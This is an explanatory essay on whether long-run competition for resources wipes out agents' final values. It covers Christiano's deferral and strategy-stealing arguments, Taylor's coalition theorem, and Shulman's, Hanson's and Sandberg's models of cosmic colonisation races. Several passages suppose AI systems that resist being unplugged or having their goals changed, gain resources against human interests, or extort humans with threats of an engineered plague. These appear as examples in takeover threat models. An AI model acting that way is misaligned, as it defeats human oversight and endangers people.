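# Competing for resources while keeping final values intact

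## The argument and the terms it uses

Most goals are easier to reach with more money, land, energy or power, so agents who want very different things may act in much the same way for a long time. Some writers on the long-term future conclude that competition need not favour any particular values, because an agent can compete as its rivals do now and later use what it gains for what it cares about. The older, opposite view is that a long enough struggle for resources eventually eliminates every value except the wish to win it.

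Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first agent starts making people happy at once while its rival spreads, the rival will soon hold almost everything. So the first agent has a reason to wait. It can take territory by the same methods and at the same pace, or join with others to stop the rival's spread, and start making people happy once its share is safe. AI researcher Paul Christiano used this example in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) to argue that evolution does not favour self-interest as such. The argument applies to agents of any sort, whether people, organisations or machines.

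The happy people and the copies are final values (also called "terminal values"), things an agent wants for their own sake. Territory is an instrumental value, which each agent wants because it helps to get something else. An agent's flexible influence is its money, power and other resources whose use it can decide later. Deferral means putting off spending on final values until competition has eased or ended.

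Selection makes a trait more common when the trait helps its bearers to survive, multiply or dominate. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano's post, applied a standard equation of evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation, to groups with different values:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group propagates, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups, weighted by their shares. For any two groups i and j, the average cancels, and the logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ changes at the rate fᵢ − fⱼ. If two groups grow equally fast, their ratio stays constant, however much their values differ. If one group has a steady lead of 0.1 per unit of time over everyone else, it grows from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 46 units, and eventually to nearly all of it.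 Competition therefore favours certain final values if and only if holding other values lowers f. The growth penalty is the amount by which holding those other values lowers a group's f relative to a rival's.

### The argument in premises

Christiano wrote the argument as running prose. Set out in steps, it comes to this:

1. An agent that cares about what happens in the future has reason to survive and to gather resources, whatever it is that the agent cares about.
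2. An agent that plans well enough can act on this reason, whatever its final values are.
3. Selection acts on what agents do: whether they survive, how fast they grow, what they take and hold.
4. Therefore selection does not discriminate among the final values of agents that care about the future and plan well.

A distinction in Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, makes the third premise easier to accept. Carlsmith, who doubts the argument as a whole, separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. A parent who hires a guard for the children supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parent values. Only the guard has to be good at guarding. Similarly, an agent could value something useless in a fight, as long as whatever fights for it is as good as what fights for its enemy.

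The conclusion does not cover agents who are indifferent to the future. Christiano separately expected those agents to lose influence to patient ones. The conclusion is also not good news in itself, because it applies to horrible values as well as admirable ones. Christiano was optimistic because of two further beliefs. He thought that altruists would account for most of the value in the world even if they held only 1 per cent of the resources, because self-interest gives nobody a reason to create large populations or to make sure that they are happy. He also thought that humanity's long-term preferences, once short-term interests fall away, would be only modestly worse than his own, "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000".

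Crawford's objection to the second of these beliefs is that religious and political fanatics also care about the far future. In one run of his model, people who share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent of the population with a propagation rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group climbs to just over 20 per cent and then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. But the fanatics' faster rate is an input to the model, and the dispute is about whether final values affect growth in this way. Crawford expects that they do because fanatics recruit well in times of fear and are more willing to use violence. He thinks nobody should be confident that the fanatics will lose, though he does not think they must win.

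The conclusion also does not strictly follow from the premises. An agent may have some reason to gather resources and still gather them more slowly than a rival who wants nothing else. Under the premises, every agent has a reason to raise f, but strict neutrality requires f to be equal across agents. Christiano's wording is looser here, since the agent in his example only means to keep "a reasonable share" of the resources. On that reading, a small growth penalty does little harm if competition ends soon, but a great deal if it continues indefinitely.

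### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The first premise is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final values will want many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that this robot needs computing power to run its search and would want money for chess books and tutors. It will resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot wins no games, and it will resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

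The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He argues that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even agents with modest goals may seek more resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to arrange it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

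Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition assumes that acquiring resources takes little effort, as it might once a single self-reproducing probe could settle a large part of the universe. The case is also strongest for an agent with no serious rivals. Where agents of similar power compete, Bostrom allows that gathering more may not be worth the effort, since a late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". Christiano's argument is about agents with rivals, so it applies the thesis where Bostrom was least sure of it. Rivalry does give an agent a separate reason to acquire resources, because another agent may take whatever it leaves, but that reason is weaker when the agent is less likely to get there first.

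The second premise, that good planners can do this whatever they value, requires planning ability to be independent of final values. If great intelligence brought particular values with it, selection for good planning would also select for those values. Bostrom defends this independence as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is the only sense of intelligence the second premise needs.

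Competition may produce agents of this kind. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on his 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person will travel in circles and use up their resources, and anyone who notices can take their money. Economic rivals and competing species both exploit mistakes like this, and so push one another towards more rational behaviour. But this pressure applies only to weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, so a habit of neglecting the distant future might go unexploited for a long time.

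### Why history looks different

Few living things resemble the patient agent who expands now to get something else later. Christiano admitted this needed explaining and offered two explanations.

One is that animals rarely start from an outcome far off in time or space and work out what would bring it about. Their behaviour is mostly local, and any larger aim that an observer sees in it emerges from many drives and rules of thumb. Such a creature will expand only if it already has wants that lead it to expand. One that cared about something else could not work out that expansion would help, and its descendants would dwindle in number. Christiano thought that human organisations have a milder form of the same problem. Those that value growth for itself grow aggressively, while the others find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising what they stand for.

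The other explanation is that agents have had no way to copy their values into their successors. People who care about the distant future would like their descendants to share their values, but children are, in Christiano's phrase, "very lossy copies", and each generation starts with new values. Similarly, a foundation can extend its influence only by hiring, and new staff bring the values of the wider population, so over the decades the foundation's aims drift back towards ordinary ones. Selection can work only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and long-range aims have not been passed on that reliably.

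Both explanations are plausible, though Christiano gave no data for either. But if history looks as it does because past agents did not satisfy the argument's premises, it can provide little support for the argument. The argument is then only a conditional claim about agents that plan well and pass on their values intact. Christiano thought that machine intelligence might make such agents possible for the first time.

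A reader commented under the post that Christiano's argument seemed to assume that people will build such agents before much more evolution has taken place, that the agents will have the altruistic values people still hold by then, and that they will survive alongside other kinds of competitors. Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with what happens to values in the short term, and put the chance that people would manage the transition between 50 and 90 per cent. He was more confident that the agents would survive, arguing that a competitor that cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run unless it wins some irreversible victory early on. The reply was that the planners humans can actually build in time may be too inefficient to compete if they must also keep their values fixed. This seems the more serious difficulty, because it applies even if the argument about ideal planners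 is correct.

### The opposing worry

An agent that uses resources for anything but growth is at a disadvantage. Leisure, art, care for the weak and perhaps even consciousness use resources that a leaner rival puts into expansion. The leaner rival gains ground, and a still leaner one gains ground on it, until only what contributes to growth is left. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating "all forms of being that we care about". *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares the process to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that shed whatever copying did not require and so outcompeted the original. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, applies the same reasoning to space, where agents who want resources for any purpose besides duplicating themselves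 might slowly lose out to agents who want only to duplicate themselves.

This worry rests on the assumption that having a value means using resources on it now. Deferral is a reply because an agent that defers uses no resources on its purpose during the contest. The two sides therefore disagree about whether having a purpose is still a disadvantage before the agent acts on it.

The main historical example supporting the worry is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. According to Assadi, over thousands of years foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Those who started farming successfully copied their rivals but gave up the foraging life. This counts heavily against deferral for anyone who values a way of living,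 since that can't be postponed for a few thousand years. It is a much weaker objection for someone who aims at a distant result, which they might have pursued as well by farming as by foraging.

The strength of selection may depend on which values are competing. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on the values of spacefaring civilisations, claims that values more conducive to expansion will control more territory, but concedes that agents with other aims could colonise first and pursue those aims afterwards, in which case selection would be weak. An agent that hates to pollute space wants to expand far less than one that loves to spread, but two agents with different plans for the same galaxies may hardly differ in how much they want to expand.

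Millidge answers the worry differently in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. If he is right, some good values help their holders compete and need no deferral. But they survive only while they are useful, and Millidge says that they depend on conditions such as roughly equal power and repeated dealings. Deferral, if it works, would also preserve values that give no competitive advantage.

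### What has to hold

Competition leaves final values intact only if the competing agents meet six conditions. Carlsmith's talk describes several of the ways agents can fail to meet them.

1. They can copy one another's strategies. An agent under a side constraint, a rule that holds even when breaking it would serve the agent's goals, may refuse to lie or steal where a rival does both. Crawford adds that people who care most about the long run may hesitate over drastic steps that a careless rival would simply take.
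2. Having a purpose costs little. A pure expander, an agent that wants only to grow and take resources, need not keep anything back for later use.
3. They are patient, which is to say that they discount later results very little relative to earlier ones. An agent in a hurry will spend while others save.
4. Few of their values are of the kind that cannot wait. If the most competitive strategy causes suffering, an agent that minds suffering pays for the strategy as soon as it adopts it.
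5. Their goals stay the same for as long as they defer. Preventing value drift takes effort, and a rival that does not care what its successors want can save itself the expense.
6. There comes a time to spend. An agent that defers for ever does exactly what a pure expander does.

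## Copying a rival's way of gaining resources

Writers on the long-term future use "strategy-stealing", a term from game theory, to mean copying the way one's rivals compete. There are proofs that copying can protect a group's share of resources, but only in a particular kind of contest, and most of the dispute is about how closely real competition resembles that kind.

### From board games to coalitions

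In the board game Hex, Red and Blue take turns colouring the cells of a symmetric board of hexagons. Red wins with an unbroken path from top to bottom and Blue with one from left to right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has a path, so there are no draws. The mathematician John Nash proved that the player who moves first can always win, and *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) retells the proof. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could colour any cell, pretend from then on to be the second player, and follow that strategy. An extra cell never hurts in Hex, so the first player would also win. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and because someone must win, the first player has one.

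The proof works because the two sides are interchangeable and an extra move does no harm. It fails for chess, where sometimes every available move makes a player's position worse.

It also gives the first player no idea what to play. Bodwin and Grossman show how serious this gap can be by taking any game without draws in which it is hard to tell who will win, and adding an opening step in which one player chooses a side. That player certainly has a winning strategy, but finding it means working out which side wins. They then prove that in a general class of games that includes Hex, finding the best first move is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, though some games in the class are easy. So an agent may be unable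 to find a good strategy even when one exists.

AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a result that is closer to real competition because it involves many players dividing a prize. In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (Taylor, 2017), each player picks an action from the same list and then receives a share of the prize. The shares depend on everyone's actions and possibly on some unknown fact about the environment. A game is unit-sum if no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1. It is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else, so a player's identity doesn't affect their share.

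Taylor's theorem states that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation if it knows the other players' policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The guarantee holds whatever the unknown fact is, so the coalition does not need good guesses about it.

Christiano's example, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), is the case where k is 100. Humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an AI system with goals that nobody intended controls the other 1 per cent. If each per cent counts as one player, the proof goes as follows:

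1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. Each group independently adopts the AI's policy.
3. There are now 100 equal parties following one policy, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each party expects 1/100, and the 99 human groups together expect 99/100.

This is an expected share, so if a single party takes everything, the humans have a 99 per cent chance of being that party.

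Taylor points out that the proof allows for the possibility that a small group can keep its plans secret more easily than a large one. The 99 groups act independently, so nobody has to share a secret with more people than the rival does. But each group must be as well coordinated as the rival and know the rival's policy.

The theorem gives a minority no such protection. Taylor shows this with a game in which everyone names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 1,000. A coalition with more than half of the players can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the same number, so the outsiders together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize, even though they can use any strategy the majority uses. This matters because an agent with unusual values will often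 be in the minority. A small agent may keep its share if agents with many different values each compete alone, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Even a majority can get less than its proportional share if it does not divide evenly into copies of its rival. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour each pay a dollar, and those who chose the less common colour split the money. Two players agree to choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, the pair gains three dollars, and if they split two and one, the pair gains 50 cents. The three can copy the pair once, but the leftover player loses money to both pairs. When the payoffs are rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, three-fifths of the players get at most half of the prize, which is the share the theorem guarantees them. A commenter under Taylor's post concluded from games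 like this that nobody can improve the guarantee.

Taylor herself raises a harder problem, which is deciding what counts as the same action. The best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has, so a landlocked country cannot copy a naval power by building ships. The theorem therefore applies only if an "action" means a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gaining resources, and it is often unclear how to infer such a general method from what a rival does.

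*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog post, gives the example of a hedge fund that holds most of the wealth in its market. The fund could in theory keep its share by trading as its competitors do, but they hide their strategies, and the fund might be unable to carry them out even if it knew them.

### Why Christiano treats copying as the default

Christiano assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. He did not claim that the theorem applies directly to the world.

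He first argues for the assumption on the grounds that what is achievable in the long run depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet change. Settling space sooner would bring in somewhat more resources, but present decisions shift the date by decades, which is short compared with the timescales of astronomical events. So unless people cause their own extinction, their choices mainly affect how much each person's preferences count, which would make the contest close to unit-sum.

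He also thinks that much of this weight comes from resources, and that methods of gaining them are easy to copy. An AI that works for humans can make the same investments as one that does not, and the only difference is who receives the money. Some methods, such as preferring to work with those who share one's values, depend on other people. A majority can copy a minority that does this, but not the other way around, because a minority has fewer people to work with.

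Christiano admitted that there "isn't a clean argument" for the assumption. In one of his counterexamples, a parliament has obscure rules that allow a manoeuvre favouring one set of values, with no equivalent for the others. The majority might then have to replace the parliament, and he was unsure whether even that would be enough. He proposed treating copying as the default and looking for ways it could fail, and said that anyone who found enough of them might eventually abandon that default.

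Many readers seem to have reached that point. Under the post, 23 people gave their probability that the assumption is accurate enough to act on. The median was 28 per cent, and only four answers were above 50 per cent. The respondents were familiar with the idea, but they were volunteers from one online forum, so the poll is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote many of the comments, suggested that the assumption is really a goal that people could work to make true, for instance by learning to build AI that reliably acts for them. He added that this would be worth doing only if success were feasible and would get them most of what they want. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

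### Strategies that a majority cannot copy

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter under the post, sorted most of them by cause:

- Some goals make influence easier to gain. It may be easier to build AI systems or institutions that pursue them, to form coalitions around them, or to persuade people of them.
- The contest is not unit-sum. Some agents can threaten to destroy part of the prize, or take risks with it.
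- People want more than long-term influence. They want to stay alive and in touch with one another, and they have many other wants in the present.

This leaves out value drift between generations and a speculative worry about simulated worlds. An agent's present wants affect how much it is willing to spend on competing. The failures that matter most for copying are those where a rival has a strategy the majority could not use even if it were willing to spend as much.

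Threats are the clearest case of a strategy that a rival may gain nothing by copying. Suppose 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values, and the remaining 1 per cent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it already holds nearly everything that the threat would destroy. The physical vulnerability of humans makes the imbalance worse. Christiano imagined an AI that cares only about paperclips and threatens to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems on which people depend. Humans may be able to make a counter-threat, since machines need complicated infrastructure that someone could attack. As a last resort, humans could also put some people in cold storage and revive them later, though most people would hate a world in which that was necessary. Christiano was unsure how serious such bargaining problems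 are, but could imagine them being very serious.

Agents who care little whether the world survives have an advantage, because they can use powerful but dangerous methods that others avoid. They may benefit even without using those methods. Suppose two groups compete for the future, and either could launch a technology that has a 60 per cent chance of bringing it victory and a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything. If neither launches, each has an even chance of winning. The cautious group values its own victory at 100, the rival's at 70 and destruction at 0. The reckless group values its own victory at 100 and everything else at 0.

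The reckless group will launch if it gets the chance, since a 60 per cent chance of victory is better than a 50 per cent one. If the cautious group has to decide first, waiting is worth 42 to it (60 per cent of 70), launching is worth 60, and giving up is worth 70, so it gives up. Both groups had the same options, and the cautious one lost because the dangerous option was worth less to it. If the two could bargain, they would avoid the danger, but the reckless group would still insist on at least a 60 per cent chance of winning, because it could get that by launching. The cautious group's caution would therefore still put it at a disadvantage.

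Christiano still did not consider recklessness a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai answered that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AI systems that share this goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought their case might deserve separate treatment. Finnveden described a milder problem, which is that small groups have less incentive to help prevent a catastrophe. They benefit as much as anyone when large groups prevent it, and can spend what they save on gaining influence. The majority can respond by making everyone contribute, if it has the means.

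Persuasion favours values that are easy to argue for. If people find a simple ideology more convincing than a complicated one, its supporters can grow by recruiting, and their opponents cannot match that growth merely by spending as much on recruitment. If an AI is meant to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can change what that person wants instead of killing them. People could defend themselves by limiting contact with anyone who might manipulate them, but Christiano expected them to want to keep talking to one another despite the risk. He considered unequal powers of persuasion a more important problem than the fragility of human bodies, because they matter even before anyone builds powerful AI. Crawford's fanatics, for example, need no AI to grow fast, because they recruit well.

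Simple goals may also make coalitions easier to form. People who all want one easily measured thing can check that their allies are pursuing it, while people with complicated values may suspect one another or disagree about their aims. Taylor's proof partly answers this concern because the 99 groups do not have to cooperate with one another, so a majority can be badly divided and still keep its share. But the symmetry fails if the members of any one group cannot work together as well as the rival does.

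Christiano expected groups with diverse preferences to come close to efficient arrangements in the long run, because otherwise there would be changes every agent preferred. Simple goals would then bring mainly an early advantage. Wei Dai was less sure. Coordination could remain hard, especially across cosmic distances, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that governing is hard. An early advantage could also be enough if the winners used it to shut others out.

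Christiano thought the most important failure was that people may know how to build capable AI but not how to make it pursue the goals they choose. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up trying to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. In less extreme cases, goals that are easy to check have the advantage, because developers can test whether a system achieves them. The majority's only real options are to solve this problem or to keep such systems from gaining power.

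Institutions may have a similar bias if large organisations work best when pursuing something measurable. Christiano thought this was a real but smaller problem, because institutions are still weak compared with the people in them. A company of 10,000 may be much smarter than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends.

Carlsmith treats the difficulty of directing AI as separate from the question of whether good values can compete. Better engineering could remove that difficulty without changing anyone's values. But an agent that is at a disadvantage because of what it values, like the cautious group in the example above, would still be at a disadvantage even if every agent had an AI that did exactly what it was told.

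### Can people copy a strategy they do not understand?

Wei Dai's main objection was that people make mistakes about their own long-term interests. The AI systems Christiano hoped for would be corrigible, meaning they would accept correction and leave their users in control. Wei Dai argued that such a system would have to respect its users' mistakes, and so would do worse than a rival that plans for the long term with superhuman skill. People often don't see the point of a subtle strategy, and so cannot ask for it. They might also care too little about the distant future now and regret it later, after more patient rivals had taken most of the resources.

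Christiano replied that he imagined the AI finding its strategy by whatever procedure its rival had used, rather than watching the rival and imitating each step. The user could ask the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" without naming a plan. Even an AI that understood nothing else about its user should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals.

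Wei Dai then asked what would happen if the user failed to see that some resource was valuable, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano answered that a user who expected the rivals' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather the same ones, and an AI that understood this would do so. Wei Dai still found this too abstract and gave chess as an example. A person playing against a superhuman AI can see that the opponent is getting the better position, but knowing this does not help. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another AI that plays directly to win.

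In chess this remedy carries no risk, because the rules state the goal completely. It is riskier for people who have not yet worked out what they want, since they must be able to take control back once they have. Similarly, a business owner can rely on a brilliant manager whose plans the owner cannot follow, but this works only as long as the manager is acting for the owner. Christiano said that alignment is supposed to provide a procedure as good as the rival's, so his reply succeeds only if alignment has been solved. He also granted that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and that this probably belonged on his list. The objection therefore does not refute the assumption for ideal planners, but it is strong when applied to actual people, who would have to trust an adviser whose reasoning they could not check.

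### Contests that agreement can end

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave everyone worse off than they could have been from contests in which one side's values give it an advantage. Discussions of competition often conflate the two. Participants in a race could in principle agree to stop, because they would all prefer to, but agreement cannot remove an advantage that comes from one side's values.

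A race for resources can leave everyone worse off without favouring anyone's values. Suppose two groups hold 100 units of resources each and compete for new territory worth 200. Each can spend part of what it has on the race, and they divide the territory in proportion to what they spend. If both spend 50, neither can gain by spending more or less. They split the territory equally, and each ends up with 150. If they had agreed to divide it without racing, each would have had 200. Copying each other kept their shares equal, but both lost a quarter of what they could have had. Carlsmith's examples are arms races and a race to settle the universe in which everyone uses up resources to go faster. He expects better technology to make binding agreements easier, though he concedes that this could go wrong in many ways.

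An agreement of this kind only works between parties that want to avoid the waste. A maker of paperclips would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, but an agent that values only expansion might not object. Carlsmith thinks the usual answer to such rivals is to prevent them from arising or growing too strong, and that the best futures would require a good deal of this. It also frightens him, because it takes a great deal of central control, and whoever has that control could become a tyrant or halt all growth and experiment.

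Real contests can involve both problems at once. In the example of the dangerous technology, both groups could gain from a bargain that prevented a launch, but any such bargain would still favour the reckless group. So an agreement may appear to settle a contest while preserving one side's advantage.

Carlsmith admits that his test of the assumption is slightly unfair, because he can choose any rival from the whole range of possible values, and it would be astonishing if none had an advantage over a given set of values. A rule against lying or a need to protect fragile humans is no handicap against a rival with the same constraint. It matters which rivals actually appear, and the most dangerous ones may never do so. Carlsmith also doesn't think competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

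## Calculating what it costs to carry a purpose while expanding

An agent that copies everything its growth-only rival does must also use resources to preserve its own purpose. How much this matters depends mainly on whether it uses those resources once or continually.

### One-off and recurring costs

Suppose two agents start out equally large, and one of them grows more slowly because of its values. If their growth rates differ by d, then after a time t the slower agent's size, as a fraction of the faster one's, is

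exp(−d·t)

If two agents start at the same size and one grows one percentage point a year more slowly, it is 37 per cent as large as its rival after 100 years and about 0.005 per cent as large after 1,000. Ordinary generosity can produce this gap. If both agents earn 5 per cent a year on what they own and one gives a fifth of its earnings to a cause, it grows at 4 per cent and the other at 5.

A one-off cost is much less dangerous than a recurring one. An agent that gives away a tenth of its wealth at the start and then grows as fast as its rival will always be 90 per cent as large. A recurring cost of a tenth of a percentage point a year does the same damage after about 105 years, and after 1,000 years it leaves the agent 37 per cent as large as its rival.

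The fraction lost depends only on the product of the yearly gap d and the number of years t, and is roughly equal to that product when it is small. An agent that expects to compete for 10,000 years and is willing to fall 1 per cent behind can therefore accept a gap of one ten-thousandth of a percentage point a year.

Deferral removes most of the recurring overhead. A small amount remains because an agent that spreads by copying itself has to put its purpose into every copy.

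### Ten billion light-years with a payload

In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated this remaining cost for a race across the universe. In his scenario, two neighbouring civilisations begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible.

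Both would send out probes that build copies of themselves wherever they land. Each probe would need an AI to run it, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge, which might come to many exabytes of data. Shulman guesses that instructions to start producing happy lives once the race is over would add about one part in a billion, or one gigabyte per exabyte, which is enough for a thousand long books. The instructions could be shorter if they only required the probe to obey orders that arrive later.

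Data also accounts for little of a probe's mass. The engines, fuel, shielding and building machinery could outweigh it by orders of magnitude, so Shulman supposes that carrying the purpose might slow the probes by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light crosses in less than four days. Meteorite impacts, exploding stars and the uneven spacing of stars would all make more difference.

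These numbers are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the true penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would end up 10,000 light-years behind, roughly a tenth of the width of the Milky Way. The conclusion fails at a penalty of around one part in a thousand, because the Eudaimonians would then be 10 million light-years behind and the Locusts could settle whole groups of galaxies before the Eudaimonians arrived.

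Shulman's argument also depends on the race ending. The universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond some billions of light-years recede too fast for any probe launched now to reach them, so selection has limited time to work. Shulman concedes that if there were unclaimed galaxies in every direction forever, any speed penalty would be too much. After a trillion trillion light-years, a penalty of a trillionth would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before. The argument also requires the instructions to stay intact throughout the journey, and Shulman relies on error-correcting copies for this.

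Shulman is less precise about waste, and does not estimate how much of the universe it would consume. Locusts left behind at a settled star would keep using it up for tiny gains. They might take apart whole solar systems to launch rockets with one chance in 10 trillion of catching up with the frontier, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the leaders go very slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would also do some of this at first, whenever a faster frontier brought them more than they burned. As the universe filled up, they would have less reason to, and they would not burn the last galaxies because they would want to use them. Shulman therefore expects most of the waste to come early.

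### A frontier with nothing to spare

Economist Robin Hanson had earlier described a race in which waste is the rule. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up a colony at each one, and launch more seeds from there. He assumed that the colonists differ in their values and act independently, that technology has stopped improving, and that an empty oasis belongs to whoever lands first. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony at the edge of the settled region founds is

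G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has built up by launch, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must send for one to survive the journey.

If G were above 1 at the edge, some colonists could launch a little sooner, or aim a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until the colonists at the edge are moving as fast as they can while still replacing themselves, at which point G equals 1. They then have no spare resources, so if a seed takes more resources to make, a colony must wait longer before launching, and its descendants fall behind.

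Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), described how such colonists might live a million years from now. They spend little on luxuries and grow each colony as fast as possible, without regard for what happens to the oasis after the seeds have gone. Those who fall behind take wild risks to catch up. Colonists in a hurry ignore resources that yield growth only slowly, so Hanson compares the region they leave to land after a wildfire, where the kindling has gone but the tree trunks still stand. Even the harshest version of the race therefore leaves resources for an agent that does not mind slow returns. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

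He also allowed for an exception that brings him close to Shulman. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind for good at oases far from the edge. Selection acts against this only weakly, because those oases could have contributed almost nothing to the race. The colonists who stay can hold what they have, since conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than the conqueror gained. Long after the frontier has passed, each type of colonist therefore holds a share of the settled territory that depends on how many of its ancestors were at the edge and how often they left someone behind, and a type that never leaves anyone behind ends up with none.

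Hanson made much the same point in a comment under Shulman's post. He agreed that a group controlling much of the initial frontier could control much of whatever is left unburned. But he said the group must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis only when it is too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

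Given that condition, the two writers disagree mainly about how many generations the race will take. Suppose that leaving colonists behind reduces a lineage's descendants at the edge by one part in a million in each generation. If each journey covers ten light-years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations, and the lineage loses only 1 per cent of its descendants there. After ten million generations, it would have almost none left at the edge. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so his colonists stop often and selection has many chances to act. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, a tiny loss per generation has few generations in which to build up.

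Hanson thinks strong central coordination could prevent the race, but only if it starts early. While the home region is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows and colonists have scattered at high speed, its threats and rewards can no longer influence them.

### How a small lead in resources can win everything

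The calculations so far suggest that an agent needs very few resources to carry a purpose, but they do not show that an agent with average speed and luck will keep its share. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) studied how fast a civilisation with perfected technology could settle everything within its reach, and what would happen if two groups raced each other.

In his model, a group with total mass R turns a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. More probes means slower ones:

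v = c √(1 − f²)

Here v is the speed of the probes and c is the speed of light. A group that puts half its mass into probes can launch them at 87 per cent of the speed of light. If it puts in only a tenth, it gets a fifth as many probes, but they travel at 99.5 per cent.

If two groups start from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the richer group can send an identical probe to every destination the poorer group has chosen and use its extra resources to make its own probes faster. For example, if the groups hold 51 and 49 per cent of the resources and the poorer one turns half of its mass into probes, the richer one can match them one for one and still have more energy for each. Its probes then travel at 87.7 per cent of the speed of light, compared with 86.6 per cent for the poorer group's. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they reach a galaxy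 a billion light-years away almost 15 million years earlier. The richer group also arrives first at every other destination, so it takes everything.

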